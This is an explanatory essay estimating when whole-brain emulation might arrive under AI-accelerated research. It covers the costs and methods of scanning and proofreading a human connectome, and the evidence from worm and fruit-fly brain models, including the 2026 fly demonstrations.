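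If a procedure has thirty steps and each works 95% of the time, the whole procedure succeeds only about one time in five. AI could help by making each step more reliable. If each step worked 99% of the time, the procedure would succeed about three times in four. But somebody would still have to carry out all thirty steps, and a failure near the end would waste the time spent on the earlier ones.

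In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks about five years is possible. Part of the improvement comes from an AI system that cuts the human labour of checking traced neurons by a factor of about 80. The rest comes from new ways of swelling and colouring brain tissue, developed in the laboratory. Once AI has nearly eliminated the checking, improving the AI further saves very little time, and most of the remaining time is spent preparing and imaging tissue.

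Neuroscientists as a group expect a much longer wait than Schons does. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists, both memory specialists and researchers from the wider field, for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median respondent expected an emulation of the worm *C. elegans* around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that a brain's preserved structure would in principle be enough to build a successful emulation.

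These dates are best read as a rough measure of how difficult neuroscientists think the problem is. Neuroscientists are not necessarily good at predicting technology a century ahead, and most respondents probably assumed that humans would do the research. The survey is still a useful check on Schons's optimistic case, which puts a mouse emulation about thirty years earlier than the median respondent did.

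### Turning a date into a delay

A forecast that ignores automated research can still be useful if the years remaining when that research begins are divided by an assumed speed-up. Suppose automated research begins in 2028 and makes every part of the work ten times faster. A forecast of human emulation in 2048 then moves to 2030, because the remaining 20 years shrink to two. The table applies the same calculation to other forecasts and speed-ups.

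| Forecast without automated research | Years left in 2028 | Delay at 3 times the speed | Delay at 10 times | Delay at 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, best case (2048) | 20 | 6.7 years | 2 years | 8 months |
| Sandberg's 2014 model, median (2064) | 36 | 12 years | 3.6 years | 14 months |
| Schons, 50 years late (2098) | 70 | 23 years | 7 years | 2.3 years |
| Neuroscientists, median (2125) | 97 | 32 years | 9.7 years | 3.2 years |

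If research ran ten times faster, emulation would follow automated research by less than ten years, even going by the neuroscientists' date in the next century. People can therefore agree with the survey about how hard emulation is and still expect it in the late 2030s. Amodei's view fits the same row of the table, since a problem that would take human scientists about a century would be solved at the end of his window.

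The delays for Schons's forecasts are probably too short. Schons's dates already assume some help from AI, so dividing them by the full speed-up counts that help twice. The calculation also assumes that the speed-up begins all at once, but laboratories would need time to install robots and learn to use AI well.

The assumption that every part of the work speeds up equally matters more. Some of the waiting has a fixed length. An experimenter who wants to know how a synapse changes over a month has to watch it for a month, and a faster computer doesn't help. If *T* is the years of work that AI can speed up, *s* is the speed-up and *W* is the waiting that nobody can shorten, then

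delay = *T* ÷ *s* + *W*

If four of the 20 years in Schons's best case were unavoidable waiting, even infinitely fast thinking would leave a four-year delay, so the overall speed-up could not exceed fivefold. A tenfold speed-up would require less than two years of unavoidable waiting, and a thirtyfold one less than eight months.

Fixed waiting also narrows the gap between optimists and pessimists. With four years of waiting and everything else thirty times faster, Schons's forecast of 2048 becomes a delay of 4.5 years and the neuroscientists' forecast of 2125 becomes a delay of 7.1 years, so a gap of 77 years shrinks to less than three. The gap narrows this much only if the later date reflects slow thinking, lack of money or lack of interest, all of which automated research could change. If it reflects a need for many more rounds of experiments, each with its own wait, *W* is larger too and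 the gap stays wide.

### Would neuroscience keep up?

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to worries about slow experiments that overall progress is an average. Even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress, they write, mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance enough to produce a century's worth of progress. This is a good defence of their claim about technology as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular technology will arrive, and neuroscience could be one of the fields that lag. They also expect less explosive progress wherever experiments are slow or expensive.

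Emulation requires both fast and slow work. Tracing neurons through images and writing efficient simulation software are computing problems. Preparing and imaging tissue is physical work, but many machines can do it in parallel. Learning how living neurons behave requires experiments on animals or living tissue, some of which take weeks or months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest ways around slow experiments, some of which suit neuroscience better than others. One is to extract more from existing data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, succeeded this way, but it was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Neuroscience has no comparable archive. According to Schons, nobody has recorded every neuron in an adult animal's brain individually. The best attempt covered about half the neurons of a *C. elegans* worm for a few minutes.

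Another suggestion is to replace experiments with accurate simulations. That could help with microscope design or the chemistry of tissue preparation. But it is circular for the central question of how neurons behave, because an accurate simulation of brain tissue is what the researchers are trying to build.

Better experimental design looks more promising. If laboratory time is scarce but AI labour is plentiful, AI could spend the equivalent of thousands of years of human work choosing each experiment and analysing the result. AI could also direct robots to run many experiments at once. Each slow experiment would still take as long, but together these methods could reduce the number of rounds of experiments.

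Under the production function, the speed-up depends heavily on how far thinking can replace experiments. Suppose thinking increases ten-million-fold over a decade, as in the conservative scenario, while the number of experiments increases only tenfold. If the two can partly replace each other, so that effective research effort is the square root of their product, effort rises 10,000-fold and the decade yields about 150 years of progress (with *p* at 1). If every discovery needs a fixed amount of experimental work, effort rises only tenfold and the decade yields about 24 years of progress, an average speed-up of 2.4, which is lower than in any column of the table.

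More laboratories could make up much of the difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Hanson, expect factories to multiply quickly once machines do the work, and those factories could also produce laboratory equipment. If experiments increased a thousandfold, even the fixed version of the calculation would yield about a century of progress in the decade. In the *AI 2027* scenario, brain scanning likewise follows a robot boom. But the calculation does not account for whether experiments can run in parallel, and a thousand laboratories could not shorten a month-long experiment to an hour.

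A shortage of experiments can slow even AI research. In September 2027 of the scenario, 300,000 copies of an AI that is better than any human researcher each think about 50 times as fast as a person, which makes them equivalent to 15 million researchers working at human speed. Yet they speed up progress on algorithms only about 50-fold, because they lack the computing power to test their ideas. This figure is an estimate, not an observation, but it comes from people who expect very rapid change, and the AI researchers in their scenario do not have to wait for living cells.

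AI's achievements in 2026 were similarly uneven. About 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). In December, Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). Computer programs checked both proofs, so the AI systems didn't need a laboratory to find out whether the proofs were right.

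The year's main biological discovery was also quick but less complete. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Its function was still unknown in early October, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). A former University of Copenhagen scientist also said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work by a team there. Existing sequencing data made the search possible, but finding out what the enzymes do requires experiments on molecules and cells.

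This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about old data and Schons's point about physical work. It is weak evidence about how fast an AI-run laboratory could work, because experiments begun in 2026 have had little time to produce results and few laboratories are set up for AI to direct. Still, progress in biology has so far been nowhere near as fast as AI's progress in mathematics. A forecast that applies a thirtyfold speed-up to every part of emulation assumes a change that has not yet happened.

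Progress could be faster than these limits suggest because the field is so small. By Schons's count, only a few hundred people worldwide work on brain emulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an early workforce of 100,000 expert-level AI researchers, and 1% of them would outnumber the human specialists. A neglected field also tends to have useful experiments that nobody has had the time or money to try, so extra effort should achieve a lot at first. The neuroscientists presumably assumed that emulation would stay a minor interest when they gave their dates. A government or company that made it a priority could get there sooner, even without a dramatic speed-up in neuroscience as a whole.

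Emulation would need someone to pay for the laboratories. Automated researchers may be cheap by then, but microscopes, animals and human brain tissue would still cost money, and other sciences would be competing for the same robots. If AI already does most paid work, investors would have little reason to fund emulation as a source of digital labour, so the money would have to come from people who want it for medicine, safety or their own survival.

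## Scanning a human brain

Laboratories already scan small pieces of brain, so scanning is the part of emulation whose cost is easiest to estimate. A human brain fills about 1.2 litres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres. The largest piece anyone has imaged finely enough to see its synapses is about one cubic millimetre. Surgeons removed it from the temporal cortex of a patient with epilepsy.

### Making a connectome

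The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the gap between two cells at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. To trace the axons and make out the gaps, a scan needs voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. Ordinary light microscopes blur together things less than about 250 nanometres apart. Researchers get round this by using electrons instead of light or by expanding the tissue.

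Both methods start with fixation, in which technicians pump preserving chemicals through the brain's blood vessels to hold its structure in place. They then cut the brain into pieces that their equipment can handle.

For electron microscopy, researchers stain the pieces with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes stand out. In one common version, a diamond knife cuts sections about 30 nanometres thick, some 33,000 per millimetre of tissue, and the microscope photographs each one. The fastest machines split their electron beam into 91 beams and can capture up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but stoppages and sample changes reduce the average to between 100 and 200 million.

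Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue using a water-absorbing polymer like the one in disposable nappies. According to the 2025 review *Nanoscale Imaging of Biological Tissues*, researchers first grow a network of the polymer inside the fixed tissue and attach the tissue's molecules, or fluorescent labels, to the network. They then digest or soften the tissue so that it can stretch, and add water. The gel swells four- to fivefold in every direction, and the labels keep their relative positions. A microscope that could resolve details of 300 nanometres can then resolve about 70.

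That is still too coarse for tracing axons, so Tavakoli and colleagues repeated the expansion with further gels until the tissue was about 16 times its original width (*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, 2025). They stained its proteins densely enough to show every cell and imaged it with a standard light microscope. The method, LICONN, resolves about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. It was the first to trace all the wiring in a piece of mammalian brain with light.

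The remaining steps are the same for both methods. Software aligns the images into a volume, works out which voxels belong to which cell, and finds the synapses. People then proofread the result for splits, where the software has broken one neuron into pieces, and merges, where it has joined two neurons. *ConnectomeBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can do this proofreading, lists missing or damaged slices and uneven staining among the problems that make the images hard to interpret.

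Even rare tracing errors matter because axons are so long. If images are spaced 20 nanometres apart, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 of them. Software that makes an error once in every 50,000 images on average will make at least one in nearly two-thirds of such axons. Many axons in a human brain run for ten centimetres or more.

### What each method can see

Electron microscopes produce the sharper images, and nearly all existing connectomes come from them. But the images are grey, and different receptor proteins look the same. Antibodies can mark one or two kinds of protein in a section, far too few to survey the brain's chemistry. An electron microscope can therefore show that two neurons connect and how large the synapse is, but not which receptors it uses.

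Researchers can stain expanded tissue with fluorescent antibodies in several colours. Tavakoli and colleagues marked proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones in the same tissue in which they imaged the wiring. They also labelled gap junctions, channels that join cells directly and are hard to find with electron microscopy. An imaging pass can cover perhaps four to six kinds of molecule, and repeated staining can raise the total to about 20, including receptor types. Each round of staining requires imaging the tissue again, so four rounds would take roughly four times as much microscope time as one. Tavakoli's team partly avoided this extra imaging by training software to predict the positions of some proteins from the structural image alone.

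Expansion microscopy is the much better candidate if a functional model requires data on the receptors at each synapse. If wiring and synapse size are enough, the choice depends on speed and price.

### Microscope time

A scope-year is the work of one microscope running for one year. With voxels of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ of them and a human brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹. A 91-beam electron microscope averaging 200 million voxels a second would need

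1.2 × 10²¹ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 6 × 10¹² seconds, or about 190,000 years.

At 100 million voxels a second the time doubles.

LICONN is currently slower. Tavakoli and colleagues imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, which takes 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope could cover 1.3 cubic millimetres in a year, and a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Much of the difference comes from the microscope, a fairly cheap standard model not built for speed. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, already collect voxels 56 times as fast. If they could image LICONN samples at full detail, the total would fall to 16,000 microscope-years.

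Nobody has demonstrated that combination. The fast microscopes reach their speed at a resolution too coarse to trace every axon, and a lens that resolves finer detail usually images a smaller area at a time. If the gain were tenfold instead of 56-fold, the scan would take 90,000 scope-years, only about half as many as with electron microscopy.

| | Electron microscopy | LICONN today | LICONN with faster optics (not yet shown) |
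|---|---|---|---|
| Voxels per second | 200 million | 17 million | 950 million |
| Tissue per scope-year | 6.3 mm³ | 1.3 mm³ | 75 mm³ |
| Scope-years for a human brain | 190,000 | 900,000 | 16,000 |
| Price of one microscope | $0.5–10 million | A few hundred thousand dollars | $175,000–250,000 |
| Molecules it can identify | One or two per section | Four to six per pass, about 20 with restaining | The same, if the combination works |

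### What the imaging would cost

If a microscope lasts four years, the electron microscopy scan would need about 48,000 machines. Maintenance over that time costs about as much as the purchase, so buying and maintaining them would cost roughly $50 billion to $950 billion. The LessWrong memo on emulation and AI uses the same scan times and gives a figure of around $100 billion, near the low end of this range.

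The Wellcome Trust's 2023 study of the mouse connectome implies a higher figure. Schons reports its estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one at the same price per cubic millimetre would cost $480–720 billion. A project of that size would presumably pay less for each microscope, but the total cost would have to fall by about 80% or more to reach $100 billion.

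Schons also estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, and later ones tens of billions. The estimate comes from multiplying the expected cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000, which is close to the ratio of neurons in the two brains. But imaging time depends on volume, and the ratio of the brains' volumes is more than twice as large.

The faster version of LICONN would be far cheaper than the present one. Finishing in one year would take 16,000 microscopes and cost $2.8–4 billion. Finishing in four years would take 4,000 microscopes and cost $1 billion or less. Present LICONN would need about 225,000 microscopes over four years, which would cost nearly $70 billion at $300,000 each. Whether a scan costs a few billion dollars or hundreds of billions therefore depends largely on an optical improvement that nobody has yet made. None of these totals includes staff, antibodies,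 storage or tracing.

### Errors in the memo's scanning plan

The LessWrong memo contains the most detailed public plan for a one-year scan of a human brain. Its author acknowledges that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the appendices, and two figures in those appendices are wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

The plan divides the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre and allows 6.5 hours to image each, but LICONN takes that long to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. A present-day LICONN microscope would take 6,500 hours, or about nine months, to image a full block. Even with optics 56 times as fast, it would take nearly five days. The memo's total of 16,000 scope-years is unaffected, because it comes from a separate and correct calculation. If each block took 6.5 hours, the whole brain would take fewer than 900 scope-years.

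The second error makes the job look harder than it is. The plan lists each expanded block as 16 centimetres wide, with a volume of four litres, so the 6,500 blocks in preparation at any time would fill 25 to 30 cubic metres. But a one-millimetre block that expands 16-fold is 16 millimetres wide and has a volume of about four millilitres. Tavakoli and colleagues' measurements confirm this, since their tissue grew from 0.95 million to 3.5 billion cubic micrometres, a factor of about 3,700. The blocks in preparation would fit in a large bucket or two, and the whole expanded brain would fill less than five cubic metres.

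The plan's estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 workers follows from about 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling per block, but it assumes that blocks a millimetre thick will expand and stain evenly. The LICONN volume was only 22 micrometres deep, and expansion usually starts with slices 50 to 70 micrometres thick. Cutting 50-micrometre slices would produce 24 million pieces instead of 1.2 million, and would require far more labour unless machines handled them in batches.

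The memo also describes a projection, that 20 electron microscopes could scan a mouse brain in four years, as though it had already happened.

### Raw data

At one byte per voxel, a human brain scan would produce about 10²¹ bytes, or one zettabyte. The sample from the epilepsy patient gives a similar estimate. Scanning roughly one cubic millimetre produced 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger, which implies 1.7 zettabytes. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons puts the world's total data storage in 2025 at tens to hundreds of zettabytes, so one uncompressed brain scan could take up a few per cent of it.

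Compression makes the problem manageable. Recent methods shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling later tracing, which would bring a zettabyte down to about eight exabytes. Renting ten exabytes of ordinary cloud storage for a year would cost about $2.4 billion, and buying the hardware would probably be cheaper. Moving the data is also feasible. A one-year scan at two bytes per voxel would produce about 600 terabits a second before compression and five afterwards. Google has built data-centre networks that carry 13,000 terabits a second.

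The finished connectome is much smaller than the images, at a few petabytes. Once researchers trust the tracing, they could in principle discard most of the images. They would probably want to keep the images of the first human brain, though, in case the functional model needs some detail that the tracing software left out.

### Tracing and correction

Tracing neurons through the images takes a lot of computing. According to Schons, processing a mouse scan on 1,000 graphics chips would have taken 226 years in 2022, but better algorithms and chips had cut this to one or two years by 2025. If computing needs scale with brain volume, a human brain would still take between 2.4 and 4.8 million chip-years, or roughly $40–85 billion at $2 an hour per chip. The LessWrong memo treats tracing as a small expense beside the microscopes. For that to be true, the cost of tracing would have to fall at least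 another tenfold or so, which seems likely given that it fell more than a hundredfold in three years.

Human proofreading has been an even bigger expense. It takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron. The Wellcome estimate for proofreading a whole mouse connectome was $7–21 billion, or $100–300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. That is dozens of times the cost of imaging it. Schons puts the current price nearer $1,000 per neuron, possibly because existing estimates tend to concentrate on the most elaborate cells.

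In the human cortex sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, and the original release included only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At the same rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, a year's work for 150 million people. The true figure might be lower, because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum.

AI has already cut this work sharply. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on past corrections by human proofreaders and tested it on the nervous system of a male fruit fly. They found that it could deliver 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure for 20% of the cost. In a second test, the system automatically attached 200,000 stray fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years. This raised the share of connections included in the finished map by only 1.3 percentage points, so the last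 few per cent of a connectome can take disproportionate work.

PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google Research released in May 2025, accounts for much of the shortening in Schons's timetable for the mouse. It learned to recognise realistic neuron shapes from thousands of corrected neurons, and it rejects any proposed join that would produce an implausible one. With high-quality electron microscope images, it lets a proofreader check 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, 84 times as much as before. If this held across a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome estimate for correction would fall to between $80 million and $250 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

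Correcting the reconstruction of a whole human brain, 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would still take about 18 billion hours at PATHFINDER's rate. Dividing the 300 billion hours from the cortex sample by 84 gives a lower figure, 3.6 billion. At $10 an hour, correction alone would cost between $36 billion and $180 billion, or between 40 cents and two dollars per neuron. Schons calculates that a billion-dollar human connectome would require a total cost of about one cent per neuron.

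AI would therefore have to cut the remaining work by at least another hundredfold. Further cuts are likely, since every human correction becomes training data for the next system. Nobody has established how many wrong connections a brain model can have and still work, so the amount of correction an emulation needs is also unknown.

E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, puts random combinations of proteins into neurons so that antibodies stain each cell a different colour. If an axon disappears into a damaged slice, software can use its colour to find it again on the other side. This would be especially useful in a human brain, where an axon ten centimetres long would cross about 100 boundaries between one-millimetre blocks. Each cut risks losing a little tissue, and there is no good estimate of what it would take to rejoin more than a million expanded blocks.

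### Progress towards a mouse connectome

The largest mouse project with published results, MICrONS, mapped one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The volume contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and software alone traced nearly all of them. According to *ConnectomeBench*, it includes about 200,000 proofread neurons, but that is probably a count of every cell in the volume. A 2025 release had about 1,700 fully proofread neurons.

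In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build what would be needed for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. Schons's five-year path to the complete connectome would cost about $100 million, though the same essay puts the cost of a first mouse in the low hundreds of millions. The lower figure is less than the Wellcome estimate for imaging alone, so it depends on expansion microscopy replacing electron microscopes at scale.

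Some of the field's money is going to smaller projects. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the first complete fruit fly connectome, is leading a $19 million effort to build a new electron microscopy pipeline. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that the pipeline will serve researchers who want to compare small samples but lack access to such equipment. Bock is deliberately not looking for another "Mount Everest" to map. Many biological questions are better answered with several small volumes than with one enormous one, so funding for ordinary science may not cover the equipment that a human scan requires.

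### Other ways to scan a brain

X-rays pass through several millimetres of tissue, so X-ray imaging could avoid most of the slicing. The best sources are synchrotrons, which are particle accelerators the size of a stadium. Researchers have used them to image individual synapses under special conditions. An international consortium called SYNAPSE plans to map a whole human brain this way and has reached one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, one X-ray beam could scan a whole brain in a little over two years.

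However, SYNAPSE's voxels are 300 nanometres wide, which is fine enough to show cells and long-range fibres but not synapses. A 10-nanometre voxel has 27,000 times less volume, so at the same number of voxels per second, the scan would take one beam about 60,000 years, and few beams are available. Finer detail also requires a larger dose of radiation, which damages the tissue before the image is complete. Expanding the tissue first would reduce the resolution required, but so far this is only a proposal.

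DNA and RNA barcodes would let researchers do part of the scan by genetic sequencing. A virus delivers a short random sequence to each neuron, the cell copies it, and researchers read the copies wherever the axon goes. This method has already shown which regions neurons send their axons to, for more than 100,000 cells in a single experiment. It has mapped individual connections for only hundreds of neurons, because the barcodes have to travel to the synapses and remain readable there.

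Delivering barcodes to neurons is much harder than making enough distinct ones. A code of 25 on-or-off markers has about 34 million combinations, so each would occur in a few thousand neurons in a human brain. But a neuron connects to only a few thousand others, and the chance that any of them shares its code is about one in 10,000. For delivery, one of the better viruses that can be injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of brain cells. The cells also have to be alive to make the barcodes, so a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying. The same applies to E11's protein barcodes.

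Scanning a living brain without destroying it would be the most attractive option, but every kind of signal has a physical limit. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1.3 millimetres, even through an opening in the skull. Magnetic resonance imaging covers the whole brain, but its sharpest images of activity have voxels just under half a millimetre wide, tens of thousands of times the width of a synaptic gap. Ultrasound cannot resolve details much smaller than its wavelength. A wavelength of 20 nanometres would need a frequency of about 77 gigahertz, roughly 3,000 times the top of the usual imaging range, and tissue would absorb it within a few thousandths of a millimetre. X-rays have a short enough wavelength, but the dose needed would kill the patient.

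The LessWrong memo also suggests that no physical channel could carry petabytes out of a living brain without harming it. This argument is weaker, because three petabytes spread over a year is about 100 megabytes a second, which a single optical fibre can carry easily. The hard part is getting a sensor close enough to every synapse. A brain has more than 100 trillion synapses, and the smallest proposed wireless implants are 50 to 100 micrometres wide, larger than most neurons' cell bodies. Much smaller devices might some day do better, but nobody has a working design.

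## Turning a wiring diagram into a working brain

A connectome cannot run on a computer without a functional model. Laboratories have complete connectomes for a worm and a fly, so those animals offer the best evidence of how much of the functional model can be inferred from the wiring.

### What the wiring leaves out

One can write a connectome as a large table of the number of synapses from each neuron to every other. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, calls this a partial but important set of constraints on a simulation. According to Mineault, the table lacks the strength of each synapse, the current it passes, the delay before a signal arrives, and the electrical properties of each cell, which depend on dozens of kinds of ion channel.

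The number and size of the synapses between two cells roughly indicate how strongly one affects the other, but receptors determine whether a signal excites or inhibits the receiving cell and how long the effect lasts. Electron microscope images don't distinguish between receptors, so modellers often rely on software that predicts whether each neuron excites or inhibits. A wrong prediction reverses the effect of every synapse that neuron makes in the model.

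Cells also signal without synapses, through routes that a wiring diagram doesn't show. Many neurons release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that drift through the tissue and act on any cell with a matching receptor. The worm *C. elegans* makes more than 300 neuropeptides and has about 150 receptors for them, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The effects of these neuropeptides develop over seconds to hours.

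In 2023 Randi and colleagues tested how well the worm's connectome predicts the routes signals take between neurons. They used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the connectome predicted, because of signalling outside the synapses. The worm depends unusually heavily on such signalling, so the mismatch could be smaller in a mammal.

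A connectome also records the brain at a single moment. It contains the results of past learning, but not the rules by which the synapses would have kept changing.

### A model neuron at work

The leaky integrate-and-fire model fills these gaps as cheaply as possible. Under a steady current *I*, the model's equation gives a voltage at time *t* of

*u*(*t*) = *u*₀ + *R* · *I* · (1 − e^(−*t*/τ))

where *u*₀ is the resting voltage, *R* · *I* the rise that the current would eventually cause, and τ the time constant of the leak.

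Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts, fires at −55 and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A current that would eventually raise its voltage by 20 millivolts brings it to the threshold in 27.7 milliseconds. The neuron then fires, resets to −70 and starts again, so it fires about 36 times a second. A current 50% larger doubles the rate to 72. If the current is instead 30% smaller than the original, the voltage levels off at −56 and the neuron never fires. A moderate error in the strength of a neuron's inputs can therefore stop it from firing.

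In a network, the current comes from other neurons' spikes. Suppose each synapse changes the voltage by 0.3 millivolts. A spike that arrives through 60 excitatory synapses raises the voltage by 18 millivolts, enough to make the resting neuron fire. If a second cell spikes at the same moment through 20 inhibitory synapses, the net rise is 12 millivolts and the neuron does not fire. If the modellers wrongly labelled the second cell excitatory, the voltage in the model would rise by 24 millivolts and the model neuron would fire when the real one did not.

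This model treats the whole cell as one point. In a real neuron, two inputs can combine differently depending on whether they arrive on the same branch of a dendrite or on separate branches. Multi-compartment models include this effect, but they need many more parameters for each cell, and very few of those come from measurements of that cell.

### Forty years with the worm's connectome

White and colleagues published the first connectome of *C. elegans* in 1986, after 15 years of work. It contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and 2,000 connections to muscles. The team assembled it from five animals, including a larva and a male. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms and found that as many as 40–50% of the connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

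The worm still has no validated emulation, partly because most of its 302 neurons probably do not fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, so modellers cannot simply apply the integrate-and-fire equation. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few cells, partly because inserting an electrode means cutting open a tiny animal and holding it still. Recording many neurons at once is also difficult because they move as the worm bends and crawls.

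OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began around 2011, tried to simulate the whole worm from its ion channels up. It had to borrow many of the channel properties from other species. Its simulated neurons could make a simulated body crawl, but in the version the project described in 2018, the body sent nothing back to the neurons.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, added feedback from movement to sensing. Its virtual worm senses a chemical in its surroundings, its neurons drive 96 muscles, and the resulting movement changes what it senses next. The worm zigzags towards the source of the chemical much as a real one does. The model covers only 136 neurons, fewer than half of those in a real worm, but represents each in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel and compartments less than two micrometres long.

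Much of this detail is still inferred. Zhao and colleagues checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings and assigned properties to the others according to their roles. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between pairs of neurons resembled those recorded in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is a loose match, even though the team had tuned the model to reproduce these correlations. BAAIWorm shows that a plausible set of synapses can produce one behaviour, but other sets might do so equally well. It also leaves out neuropeptides and long-term learning.

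Forty years without a working worm emulation show that a connectome is not enough, but they are weaker evidence of how hard it would be to get the rest, because there has been little coordinated effort. Zanichelli and colleagues describe scattered laboratories that collect incompatible data for their own purposes, with no institute responsible for the whole problem. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically activating and recording every neuron to find out how each responds to its inputs, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments. Ten microscopes running continuously could record for a total of 5,000 hours in three weeks, although preparing the animals and analysing the results would take much longer.

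### What the fly's wiring can do by itself

Fruit flies are better suited to simple models. Their neurons mostly communicate by spikes, and much of their behaviour is innate. Mineault gives the example of the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons wired so that a patch of activity moves round it as the fly turns. Copying those connections would reproduce much of the compass. In the mammalian cortex, by contrast, much of the function comes from learning.

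Shiu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model based on wiring alone could simulate a brain. They used FlyWire, the complete connectome of a female fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They modelled each neuron with the integrate-and-fire equation and gave every neuron the same threshold, time constant and delay. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single constant, chosen by trial and error, and made it positive or negative according to the predicted transmitter.

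When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, as it does in a fly that tastes sugar. The model also predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, and the team confirmed some of its predictions in living flies. They could adjust only one constant across the whole brain, so they had little room to tune the model to fit the right answer. This is the best evidence so far that wiring can predict function, but it concerns short, reflex-like pathways, where a signal crosses a few synapses and produces a movement, and doesn't show that the same model could sustain a fly's behavior over a whole day.

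In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected Shiu's model to a virtual fly body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an article on a technology website, describes the result. Signals from the simulated surroundings enter the brain model, activity spreads through it, and the output moves the body in a physics simulator. The fly walked, groomed itself and searched for food. Eon reported 91% accuracy, but for only a handful of behaviours. Shiu is a senior scientist at Eon and, according to *State of Brain Emulation*, holds shares in the company.

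The loop between brain and body was incomplete because FlyWire covers the brain but leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and Eon had not scanned the body. The team therefore inferred which brain activity meant an intention to move, and connected that activity to the simulated body themselves. The brain model may have started a walk or a grooming movement, but its wiring cannot have coordinated the legs. The model also had no learning rules, so the simulated fly could not remember anything.

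Nexithon's article concludes that the wiring may be the hard part of intelligence and that the neuron model can stay simple. The evidence supports this only for the innate behaviours that Eon and Shiu tested. Shiu's model comes close to meeting the 2025 survey's low standard for an emulation, since it has nearly all the brain's neurons and an accurate connectome. But it lacks the required variety of cell types, because every neuron has the same electrical properties.

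### The September 2026 demonstrations

In September 2026, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus, Google and several partners released a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. Unlike FlyWire, it joins the brain to the nerve cord. It contains about 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, with 124.2 million synaptic connections. Proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years. About 40% of the connections are between two proofread neurons, and the rest involve at least one cell or fragment that nobody has fully checked.

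MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that the map allows the first comparison of male and female brains down to the synapse. The teams found 8,069 types of neuron that are essentially the same in both sexes, 289 only in the male and 71 only in the female. Such comparisons help modellers because wiring that recurs in different flies is likely to be functional, while other wiring may be individual variation or error.

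The public was more interested in making the simulated fly perform tasks. Within days, people posted videos of the connectome playing *Doom*, moving around *Minecraft*, controlling a robot and playing *Beat Saber*, a game about slicing blocks in time to music. Some viewers worried that the virtual flies were suffering. Mineault replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the simulated brains were not conscious.

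A real fly's nervous system works in a loop. The fly's senses respond to the world, activity passes through the brain and nerve cord to the muscles, and the resulting movement changes what the fly senses next. Mineault looked for the demonstrations' code and found that most of those with code available did not complete this loop. The creator of the *Beat Saber* fly acknowledged that it had trained on one song and could not play others. It made little use of what it saw, so it had mostly memorised a sequence of movements.

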